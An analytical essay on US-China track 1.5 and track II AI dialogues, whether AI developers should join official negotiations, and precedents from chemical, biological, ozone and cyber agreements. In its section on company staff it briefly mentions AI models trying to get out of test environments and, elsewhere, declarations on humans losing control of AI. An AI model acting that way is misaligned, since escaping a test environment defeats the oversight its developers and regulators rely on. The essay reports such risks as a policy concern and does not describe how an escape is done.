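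Unofficial dialogues need money for travel and staff. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded Brookings' dialogue with Tsinghua, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Neither funder develops AI models. A company that paid for a dialogue would probably have some say over its subject and guests.

The teams consist mostly of former officials, scholars and think tank staff, and include no serving officials. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former official with seven years' experience of the Brookings dialogue, explains that this lets experts explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, while both governments can deny any part in the result.

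Most organisers keep the discussion private. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs its dialogue on the digital economy off the record but publishes the delegates' names and an agreed text, most recently in *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). This privacy protects people who express views that would be unpopular at home, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a delegate from industry pressed for better safety tests or for looser chip rules.

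A dialogue may end with a joint statement, a list of recommendations or a glossary. Participants get the result to officials by briefing them, publishing it or passing it on through former colleagues. Edelman says officials have little time for long discussions and studies of their own, and hope outside experts will do this work. Some organisers also advise governments in public. Singer, who convenes dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, has urged the two countries to compare how they test models.

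### The main dialogues

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, keeps a database of these meetings. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight track 1.5 and unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two were mainly about frontier AI safety. Most participants came from foreign policy and the military, and fewer were scientists or industry representatives.

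Concordia's count of the dialogues has since risen to 12, according to a ChinaTalk article that Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote shortly before the September 2026 summit. This seems to be the latest count. A column reposted by Jewish World Review that month also mentions a dozen dialogues since 2023, probably based on the same count. The figure covers dialogues between China and the West as a whole, so it overstates the number between China and the United States alone.

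Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds of their dialogue on artificial intelligence and international security by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS (2026). Nearly 40 people attended the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). The former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the president of Brookings, Cecilia Rouse, both spoke.

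The teams found early on that they were using the same words for different things, so they began a glossary. They compared the two governments' published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons system" and did not try to agree on a single one. They also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no record of a frontier developer taking part. The talks were mainly about military uses of AI, which former officials and officers know more about than most company researchers do.

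In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff of AI companies had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the report, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. The summary calls all three companies American, but Cohere is Canadian. Its headline is also misleading, because no Chinese companies attended. Firstpost (2024), relaying the same report, names ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu as absent and adds that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend.

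Scientists lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is also closely involved, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024, produced joint declarations on dangers such as terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and humans losing control of the technology. Concordia reports that several Chinese industry representatives attended the March meeting, but does not name their companies.

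The National Committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led an American delegation of eight that included two investors, an executive of the insurer Chubb and a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The Chinese delegation included an executive of the silicon company NSIG and officers of the semiconductor and electronics associations. Neither delegation included anyone from a frontier AI developer.

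The delegates recommended bringing AI companies into such dialogues, partly so that governments would stay aware of what the industry needs to grow, a reason that would justify inviting almost any technology company. They also proposed a high-level dialogue on loss of control between "leading labs and AI safety experts", protected from pressures in the wider US-China relationship. That dialogue would call for the few companies that train the most advanced models.

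| Dialogue | Main subject | AI companies taking part | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua, since 2019 | AI in national security | No record | Glossary, reports | Brookings; Tsinghua CISS |
| Geneva, July and October 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere | No record | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Extreme risks from AI | Unnamed Chinese industry representatives in March 2024 | Joint declarations | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
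| Digital economy, eighth round, October 2025 | Chips, AI, 5G and 6G | No frontier developer | Consensus text | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |

### Whether they prepare official agreements

In spring 2024, shortly before the official talks in Geneva, Brookings wrote that both teams in its dialogue had worked discreetly, partly to help their governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) go further in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, crediting the dialogue with having "helped lay the groundwork" for the Geneva talks. They do not explain how, and they also write for Brookings, so this is not independent confirmation.

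The official meeting in Geneva counts against the stronger claim. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and has long been involved in the dialogue, calls the meeting "shambolic". He says the two governments had not prepared diplomatically and arrived with different expectations of the agenda. By then, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times, most recently three months earlier. If their work had prepared the officials, each delegation should at least have known what the other wanted to discuss. Hass blames the governments, and he may be right, since experts cannot settle an agenda for officials who have not agreed on one.

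People who attended the Geneva talks remember the Chinese delegates treating loss of control as an academic worry. Yet two months earlier, prominent Chinese scientists had signed a declaration about that danger. Either their concern had not reached the delegation or the delegation had other instructions. No participant in the official talks seems to have publicly credited an unofficial dialogue with anything the governments agreed. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that another group of American and Chinese experts was meeting in Thailand while the officials were in Geneva, which suggests that the official and unofficial talks ran in parallel more than one informed the other.

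Former negotiators also expect less from official talks than people in unofficial dialogues do. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of a productive dialogue on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly everything. Kimmel found the participants mostly through personal contacts, and thirteen people are too few to measure the gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect if people agree more easily when they don't have to get a government to accept the agreement.

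Timing alone will not show whether a dialogue caused an agreement. A dozen dialogues have covered so many subjects, including nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, biological threats and model testing, that almost anything the governments agree on will resemble an earlier expert recommendation. An unusual definition from a glossary appearing in an official text, or a government changing its position soon after a briefing, would be stronger evidence. Testimony from an official with no ties to the organisers would also help.

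By these standards, the Lima declaration on nuclear weapons is the best case for influence. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed almost the same principle in Lima that November. But both governments already favoured it, so the dialogue can only have helped with the announcement, by showing each side that the other could accept such a statement. That would be real influence, but frontier AI developers had no known part in the dialogue and have no special knowledge of the subject.

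A more recent case offers weaker evidence of influence. In early 2026 Brookings published a report on a common understanding of the AI risks from non-state actors, and in May Bessent said the new talks were meant to address the same risks. However, Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, which would have made Bessent think about criminals and terrorists even if he had not read the report.

The glossary has not visibly affected official language. Brookings published it in August 2024 (Brookings 2025). Two years later the governments could not agree on what to call the technology, and neither had defined an AI incident. The National Committee's delegates found a similar problem with "safety", because the Chinese word *anquan* also means security. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose writer has taken part in unofficial dialogues, also notes how differently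 the two sides understand the term.

The National Committee's delegates made their recommendations in October 2025, before the official talks resumed, so their text allows a rough test of whether the unofficial dialogue influenced the governments. The delegates asked for official talks on AI safety, which the presidents agreed to seven months later. They also wanted those talks to concentrate on compatible ways of testing models, which partly overlaps with the protocol on best practices that Bessent described in May 2026. But many others had asked for the same things, and Mythos had appeared in the meantime, so the recommendations may not have been the cause. There is no sign that the governments took up the more distinctive proposals, such as a promise not to attack each other's AI data centres, a formal link between unofficial and official talks, and the dialogue between laboratories.

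Unofficial dialogues can be useful without producing an official agreement. Geopolitechs reports that exchanges among think tanks, experts and companies remained fairly active while the governments were barely talking. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, the most productive discussions of AI and military security are likely to remain unofficial, because experts can study cases and run simulations together. Because of these contacts, each country has people who know whom to call and how the other side thinks. Some of the contacts may also prevent a misunderstanding, though that would be hard to trace.

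Experts may be unable to remove the main obstacle to an agreement between the two governments. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who belongs to both the Brookings and the National Committee dialogues, argued in Foreign Policy in September 2026 that the problem is more political than technical. If so, adding company engineers would improve the discussion without making an agreement much more likely.

### What company staff can contribute

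One reason to invite companies anyway is their technical knowledge. Xu and Sun argue in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that people who build AI systems can spot complex safety problems and work on technical solutions, while foreign policy and military experts on their own tend to discuss geopolitics. This argument is more persuasive for some subjects than for others. A retired ambassador can discuss nuclear command without learning much from OpenAI, but a discussion of how a model behaves when it is trying to get out of a test environment soon needs someone who has seen it happen.

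Company staff can also take ideas from the talks directly to the colleagues who decide how to test a model. A former official has to persuade a government to adopt an idea, and the government then has to persuade or compel the developers. The Geneva meetings may have passed ideas to companies this way, since Google DeepMind heard about them without attending, but there is no public evidence that any of the companies changed its practice as a result.

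Xu and Sun also think that bringing in scientists and industry would make the discussion less political, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, met Communist Party advisers, security strategists and the directors of AI laboratories in China in the spring of 2026. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls that they always complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote computing and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, and only then discussed managing risk. The laboratory directors seem to have done the same. Beall favours tight export controls and may have been quick to notice complaints about them, but Chinese officials had raised the same subject in Geneva.

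Industry delegates have commercial interests too. The National Committee's text combines proposals on AI safety with requests for permits for less sensitive chips and for a way for companies to get off control lists. Some of these requests may be sensible, and they fit a dialogue on the digital economy. But they also show how easily participants with something to sell can add trade requests to a safety discussion.

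Frontier developers may also have a less obvious interest in how the rules are written. One person quoted by the Financial Times said that international standards for AI safety were impossible without agreement among the group that met in Geneva, and that it would be easier to get others to agree afterwards. This is probably true as far as expertise is concerned. But if leading companies write the standards, they can base them on what they already do, leaving smaller competitors to catch up. Participants in a dialogue are less likely to notice this if all the companies involved are industry leaders.

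### What they are allowed to say

US export rules limit what company staff can share in these dialogues. The rules treat telling a foreign national about controlled technology as an export, even in a conversation outside the United States. Public information is generally exempt. An engineer can therefore discuss a published safety test with a Chinese professor, but may need a licence to explain an unpublished technique if the technology is on the control list.

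The limits became more pressing in June 2026, when an order on foreign access to Anthropic's models led the company to temporarily withdraw Fable from public use. In July MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the more capable Mythos 5 was still restricted to approved American users. An order about who may use a model does not automatically forbid describing it, but a cautious company lawyer would want to check what an employee planned to say. The blacklisting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence similarly complicates the scientists' dialogue, because American companies generally need a licence to give a blacklisted organisation anything that the export rules cover.

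Antitrust law is a problem mainly when two or more developers attend a dialogue. It forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back a product could count as one even if the reason was safety. Developers run little risk by comparing published tests, but much more by comparing release dates or agreeing not to release something. They can join discussions quite freely but must be careful about signing commitments, which is one reason scientists find it easier to issue joint declarations than developers do.

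Some information may be unwise to share even when sharing it is legal. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies two dangers in these dialogues. Participants may spread knowledge of how to build systems that are better at attack, or they may reveal what their country's systems can do. Both dangers are greatest with people who work on unreleased models, who can also tell a dialogue the most about the current state of the technology. A former official knows fewer secrets and can speak more freely, but has less new information to offer.

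Companies can still attend if they choose their subjects carefully. Three developers took part in the 2023 meetings, after the organisers had briefed White House officials and the British and Chinese governments. The meetings' purpose, which was to discuss risks and encourage safety research, may have helped. When a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive refused. MacCarthy and Schonander think such a request should not be raised even in the official talks, because the idea is so politically unacceptable in Washington.

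### Chinese companies at the table

Accounts of the unofficial dialogues name few Chinese companies. Alibaba is the clearest case. Fu Hongyu, who directs the AI governance centre of its research institute, appeared in 2026 on a Tsinghua CISS podcast with other guests described as experienced in unofficial dialogues. As a policy researcher, Fu can explain Alibaba's views but does not train its models. The accounts also mention the unnamed industry representatives at the scientists' meeting of March 2024 and the unnamed laboratory directors whom Beall met. None of them mentions DeepSeek taking part in a dialogue.

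Chinese companies do have some contact with American competitors. Employees of Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu worked with counterparts from Google, Microsoft and Meta on security standards for language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. That work was technical, took place under an international body in Geneva, and gave the companies a concrete result. A private conversation about losing control of AI offers them less and could attract more attention from their own government.

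In Geneva in 2023, the Western companies could describe their own models at first hand, while the Chinese participants could at best report what developers had told them. Any understanding they reached would not have bound the developers training models in China. Tsinghua's close ties to the industry may have reduced this imbalance. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. A Tsinghua scholar may know a good deal about such a company but cannot make commitments on its behalf.

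*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends that international industry groups either admit Chinese companies to their existing discussions or set up separate ones with them. It suggests content provenance, which means marking material to show where it came from, as a particularly suitable subject. Engineers could discuss that without revealing much about a model's most dangerous abilities. The dialogue on loss of control that the National Committee's delegates want would be much harder to arrange, because Chinese developers would need to send people who work on their most advanced models. Beijing's growing caution about its companies' foreign contacts makes that less likely than when the delegates proposed it.

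## Whether companies should take part in negotiations

A careless or self-interested remark by company staff does limited harm in an unofficial dialogue. In official talks, however, delegates make offers on behalf of a state, and companies may have to comply with the resulting agreement. A company could take part by joining the delegation, or by advising officials who then negotiate without it.

Most people who want companies involved propose a smaller role than a seat in the negotiations. Singer wants American officials to consult AI developers, Xu and Sun want more industry experts in track 1.5 and unofficial dialogues, and Kimmel wants governments to use the companies' expertise but make the decisions themselves. Some objections to giving companies a seat also apply to taking their advice, since an adviser can shape a government's position without meeting the other side.

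### The case for participation

Supporters of company participation can make two arguments. The first is that governments lack the technical knowledge to negotiate about frontier models, while companies have it and can share it without bending the result towards their own interests. This argument fails if any of those three claims is false. The second depends only on companies being more likely to follow a rule they helped to write, so it would hold even if officials knew as much as the companies' engineers.

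There is good evidence that governments lack knowledge. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 discussion among analysts, describes frontier capabilities and the related security expertise as extremely concentrated. Anthropic had only just invited the European Union's cyber agency to use its Mythos model, and Chinese officials had asked for access without success. Officials who have never used a model will find it hard to say what a rule about it should cover.

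Governments could hire their own experts. MacCarthy and Schonander want the American delegation to pair senior officials with technical staff from government agencies, and they do not ask for company delegates. A government can probably find a dozen people who understand model testing for a small delegation, but if the work grew to require several hundred, it would struggle to hire them because of pay. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts inspectors' salaries at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

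Companies have much of the missing knowledge. Singer calls the developers the world's foremost experts on the products they build, which is hard to dispute. Paul Triolo, an analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, also thinks the talks need people with laboratory-level expertise. But a negotiation about AI soon reaches subjects outside the developers' expertise. Biologists, for example, are better placed to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon.

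Checking whether a country has kept a promise may depend on chips and data centres, which often belong to companies other than the AI developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the OPCW's control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, as a precedent, because frontier AI depends on computing hardware in much the same way. OpenAI also does not know what Google's unreleased models can do, let alone DeepSeek's.

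The weakest premise is that advice can be separated from interest. Singer's advice to bear the companies' interests in mind may not be enough, because governments that know less need more advice and are less likely to notice when it is slanted. An official who understood a test well could tell whether a company was protecting a trade secret or hiding a poor result, but would have had little need for the company's advice.

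Officials can reduce this problem by asking several sources. They can question competing developers separately, since each has a reason to expose the others' exaggerations. Kimmel proposes a public call for comments, like the one Washington issued on the US-China Board of Trade after the May summit, with questions such as which safety practices the industry already supports. Academics and safety organisations could then contradict the companies in public. Questioning several developers helps less when they all want the same thing, and most would probably like to disclose as little as they can.

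Companies are plausibly more likely to comply with a rule they helped to write, because they understand it, have already said it is workable, and would be embarrassed to break it. But they may also comply because they made sure the rule required nothing new. Their compliance is good evidence for including them in negotiations only if the rule makes them act differently than they otherwise would.

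### The case against participation

Critics of industry influence worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The best-known account of the idea is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping out competitors. A company usually gains more from a favourable rule about its own business than any one member of the public loses, so it puts more effort into shaping the rule. It would face even less opposition in a confidential negotiation, since few outsiders would know what was under discussion.

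Capture can weaken an agreement without anyone lying. For example, officials might ask whether developers could give outside testers a month with each new model before its release. Company engineers would list the difficulties, all of them real, and the draft might end up promising two weeks "where practicable". But a strict rule that nobody can carry out is of little use, and the engineers may be the only people able to point out that a rule is unworkable. Officials also sometimes weaken terms for their own reasons, as American negotiators did in the talks on chemical weapons.

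A large company may prefer a strict rule to a weak one if its competitors cannot afford to comply. A $20 million safety test, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Negotiators could limit the rule to the most advanced models, which few small companies can afford to train anyway. But American developers have far more money than Chinese ones, so Beijing might see an expensive test designed by OpenAI and Google as another attempt to hold China back. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure on these models the same way.

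Critics also worry that an engineer who is trying to be helpful may tell the other side too much, or that a company may call information a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing. The first risk is fairly easy to manage if officials do the talking and agree beforehand on what they may share. To manage the second, officials need the right to see the information before they decide whether it is secret, and the US government often lacks that right.

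Finally, company delegates could make it unclear who speaks for the state. If an OpenAI executive told Chinese officials that the company would accept a limit on training, the officials might mistake this for an American offer. The executive could not bind Google or Anthropic, and Washington might have no law to make any of the three companies comply. The executive would also be unelected, and one of the ChinaFile contributors already complains that citizens have little say in these conversations while a few powerful companies hold more and more of the knowledge. A delegation can largely avoid the confusion by letting only its leader make offers and calling in company staff to answer technical questions. This works for advisers, but a company would lose most of the benefit of having a seat.

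### Bargaining at two tables

Even if companies don't take part in the talks, negotiators have to consider how they will react. The political scientist Robert Putnam explained why in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes diplomacy as a two-level game. A negotiator seeks a tentative agreement with the other state, but also has to get it accepted at home by whoever can block it, such as a legislature, a ministry or a powerful industry. This acceptance may require a formal vote, or it can be informal.

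Putnam called the set of agreements that a government could get accepted at home its win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap, which is more likely when the win-sets are large. But a small win-set can help in bargaining, because the negotiator can truthfully say that people at home would never accept more. Companies that object loudly may therefore strengthen their government's bargaining position, unless their objections shrink its win-set so much that no agreement is possible.

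Companies can change the outcome of negotiations, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the two governments are negotiating over how much developers in both countries must disclose about their most advanced models, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything, including the trained model itself). American developers fear that the information would reach competitors, and their allies in Congress would block anything above 4, where 4 might be a short summary of test results. Beijing wants at least 6, which might be full results with a description of the tests, because it does not want to restrict its own companies based on a summary it cannot check. Washington can therefore accept only 0–4 and Beijing only 6–10, so even skilled negotiators could not reach a deal.

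The American developers then tell their government that they could tolerate more disclosure if only a few named officials could see the information, companies could black out details of how they built the model, and anyone who passed the information on faced prosecution. With these protections, Congress would accept up to 7. Both governments can now accept anything from 6 to 7, so they have a range to bargain over.

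The protections could also defeat their own purpose. If companies black out so much that a report scored at 6 contains little of use, Beijing may insist on 8 or more, which would eliminate the overlap.

| Situation | Washington accepts | Beijing accepts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protections | 0–4 | 6–10 | None |
| Confidentiality protections | 0–7 | 6–10 | 6–7 |
| Protections that make the reports less useful | 0–7 | 8–10 | None |

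The developers in this example change what Washington can accept by talking to their own government, without ever meeting a Chinese official. Consultation at home can therefore achieve much of what supporters of participation want. It also gives companies a good deal of power, since the developers could have prevented a deal by refusing to say what protections would satisfy them.

The model doesn't measure whether an agreement would be worth having. Disclosure at level 6 would count as a success even if it made AI no safer. The model also assumes that everyone's limits are known. In practice, governments and companies have reasons to misstate them, and Congress might have accepted level 7 if the developers had complained less.

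The most important domestic limit may come from Trump's own dislike of regulation rather than from companies or Congress, since an informal understanding between two presidents may need no vote. ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reports that in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good". Confidentiality protections would do little to change his mind. On the Chinese side, several agencies with overlapping powers may each have their own limit.

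Real negotiations also cover several issues at once, so a government can accept an unwelcome clause in return for something else, such as access to chips. Some companies, such as Nvidia, have interests in both countries and may lobby in both. Some points on a scale are also easier to agree on than others. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes a passage by the military analyst Paul Scharre on why most countries didn't use poison gas against each other in the Second World War. Scharre draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought that "no gas" worked as a limit because it was simple, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and where. Disclosure between 6 and 7 would be harder to agree on for the same reason.

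### Chemical weapons: an industry that helped

Most arms control treaties are a poor guide to the role of companies, because states controlled the weapons. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), AI differs from some military technologies because engineers in private industry and research organisations do most of the development. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans weapons that a country can make from ordinary commercial chemicals. For example, a solvent used in ballpoint ink can be turned into mustard gas in a single step. Inspectors therefore have to visit private factories.

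American chemical companies had once opposed this kind of treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, reports that part of the industry lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War later convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputations.

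The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. The industry no longer made these weapons, and the association thought it would do better to help shape the treaty than to wait for a bad one.

The companies mainly gave advice. Senior executives from ten large firms met US officials regularly to discuss open questions in the negotiations. In 1989, a conference in Australia brought the diplomats together with representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. An international industry forum then began meeting in Geneva to advise the negotiators. Also that year, a trial inspection of a chemical plant tested how the procedures might work.

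Informal contacts had begun well before this. According to IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, the Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists, ran workshops from 1974. Pugwash took participants to chemical plants and let negotiators discuss problems with industry and academic experts before the official talks were ready for them.

Chemical companies used their access to the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations partly to protect themselves. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) traces the treaty's confidentiality annex and its "managed access" provision to their concerns. Managed access lets a site restrict what inspectors see, for example by covering sensitive equipment. Plants that make the most widely traded of the listed chemicals get 120 hours' notice of a routine inspection, which may last no more than 24 hours. These provisions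 probably made the treaty acceptable to an industry that could have fought it in the Senate.

Industry wanted a stricter treaty than it got on one point. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed that inspectors should be able to visit, at random, any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. This was partly self-interest, since the existing draft covered mainly Western plants and the change would have spread the burden more evenly, but it would also have made cheating harder. The US government at first favoured the idea, then narrowed it because it did not want routine inspections at sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also resisted. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that military and intelligence secrets caused far more trouble in the negotiations than trade secrets did. Industry participation therefore does not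 always weaken an agreement, and officials may have more secrets to protect than companies do.

There is some evidence for the worry about small firms. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting duties to add only slightly to large companies' paperwork but to burden smaller ones more. When the Senate considered the treaty in 1997, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called witnesses from companies such as Dixie Chemical to its *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearing to discuss the harm the treaty would do to American business. The committee's opening statement called the treaty "dangerously flawed", so it probably had not chosen them as a fair sample. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* quotes the main small-business federation, which denied opposing the treaty and did not expect its members to be affected.

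The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, and it entered into force days later. It now has 193 parties, according to *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*. Industry support surely helped in Washington, but other events may explain more of the result. The negotiations had moved slowly for two decades before the Cold War began to wind down, and Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran had made a ban more urgent. Governments committed the best-known violations since then, such as Syria's, so those cases offer little evidence about whether companies follow rules they helped to write.

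### Biological weapons: an industry that objected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from past treaties, points out that the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations.

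American drug companies objected to routine visits. Their trade association argued that inspectors could learn valuable production secrets, and that a plant's reputation could suffer if people suspected it of making weapons. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

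The United States might well have rejected the protocol even if the drug companies had stayed silent. Their objection was among the government's reasons, but the Bush administration had others. The United States had secret research on biological defence that it did not want foreigners to see. Inspection is also technically harder in this field, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon. In its first year, the administration also turned against the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the treaty limiting missile defences, neither of which involved drug makers' secrets.

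Chemical and drug companies both worried about trade secrets, but chemical companies had more reason to compromise because they wanted to repair a reputation that chemical warfare had damaged. Drug companies had no comparable problem with biological weapons. They also had more to lose from a single lapse, because someone who obtains a production microbe can grow more of it. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, since anyone who steals a trained model can run it without repeating the work of developing it.

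### The ozone layer: an industry that changed its mind

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, spent years arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify more regulation. In 1986 it began to support an international limit. Governments signed the protocol the next year and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont did not promise to stop making the chemicals altogether until March 1988, after a new scientific assessment. Governments later strengthened the agreement to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

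DuPont's support made an agreement easier for the US government, but historians disagree about why the company changed its position. The evidence of damage had become stronger, particularly after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont also expected the United States to regulate CFCs whatever other countries did. An international limit would at least bind its European competitors, and DuPont had a good chance of selling the substitutes. All of these reasons probably contributed. The last two are a mild form of what critics of capture describe, where a large company backs a rule that its competitors may find harder to meet, although the result in this case was still good for the public.

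The timing of industry's cooperation on CFCs matters for AI. DuPont changed its position as regulation became likely and substitutes looked profitable, not because diplomats invited it to the talks. Once governments had settled on limits, engineers from industry served on the protocol's technical panels, which advised governments on what could replace CFCs and how quickly. By then, the advice supported by the companies' technical knowledge was roughly in line with their commercial interests.

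### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

Only one of the four precedents involves just the United States and China, and it is the least encouraging. During Xi's state visit in September 2015, he and Obama declared that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. American firms had been among the main victims. A 2014 US indictment of five Chinese military officers named several of them as victims, including Westinghouse and US Steel. But no company is known to have helped draft the pledge.

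Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither country trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. The record is slightly better than that, since the security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had declined. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so it may have been due more to the indictment, to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces or to hackers becoming better at hiding. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

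A formal role for companies might have helped a little. They and their security contractors held most of the evidence about who had broken into their networks, and the two governments could have agreed on how to examine it together. But hacked companies that did business in China had reason to keep quiet, and better evidence of a break-in would still not have settled who ordered it or why.

### The form of participation

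For the two successful treaties, governments decided that there should be a rule and used company expertise mainly to work out how to implement it. Neither treaty required a company to speak for a state.

The precedents are weaker evidence that participation produces agreement. The drug companies also advised their government, but they helped it find reasons to refuse. The chemical companies and DuPont differed in that they had come to see a rule as tolerable or even useful. A government that wants helpful advice from AI developers may therefore do well to make clear that some rule is coming before asking how to make it work, though Washington is currently doing neither very firmly.

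The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects needs little more than advice from companies. Developers could help officials prepare for it, and some of their engineers could join a technical working group. If the governments later want commitments they can check, they will need arrangements closer to those for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a model for involving industry in a future AI treaty.

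### Where AI differs

No earlier technology closely matches AI. RAND compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and identified partnerships between governments and companies as a common theme. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the comparison found useful lessons in each case but no perfect fit.

The most important difference is that AI companies have more to lose. The chemical industry supported a ban on weapons it no longer made, and CFCs brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for their business, so they have much stronger reasons to resist a rule that limits those models, or to shape it against a competitor. There are also only three or four such developers, so one company's preferences could easily become the industry's position. The chemical association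 had to find a position that 180 companies could accept, which probably limited any single company's influence.

AI rules may also need constant revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the chemical weapons procedures of 1997, which still largely apply, with AI capabilities that change every 6 to 24 months. An AI agreement would thus need technical advice for as long as it lasted, giving companies more chances both to correct mistakes and to weaken the rules. The advice would also involve more judgement than it does for chemical weapons. An inspector can test for sarin, which has no civilian use, but has to decide whether a general-purpose model is dangerous, often by relying on tests that its developer designed.

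AI companies already have an opportunity to work with an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In March 2026 it published a report on how AI could make chemical weapons easier to design. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* reports that the OPCW wants AI companies to engage with it, but that they have mostly been building their own safeguards. Working with the OPCW would give developers some experience of dealing with inspectors on a narrow subject, without requiring Washington and Beijing to agree on anything new.

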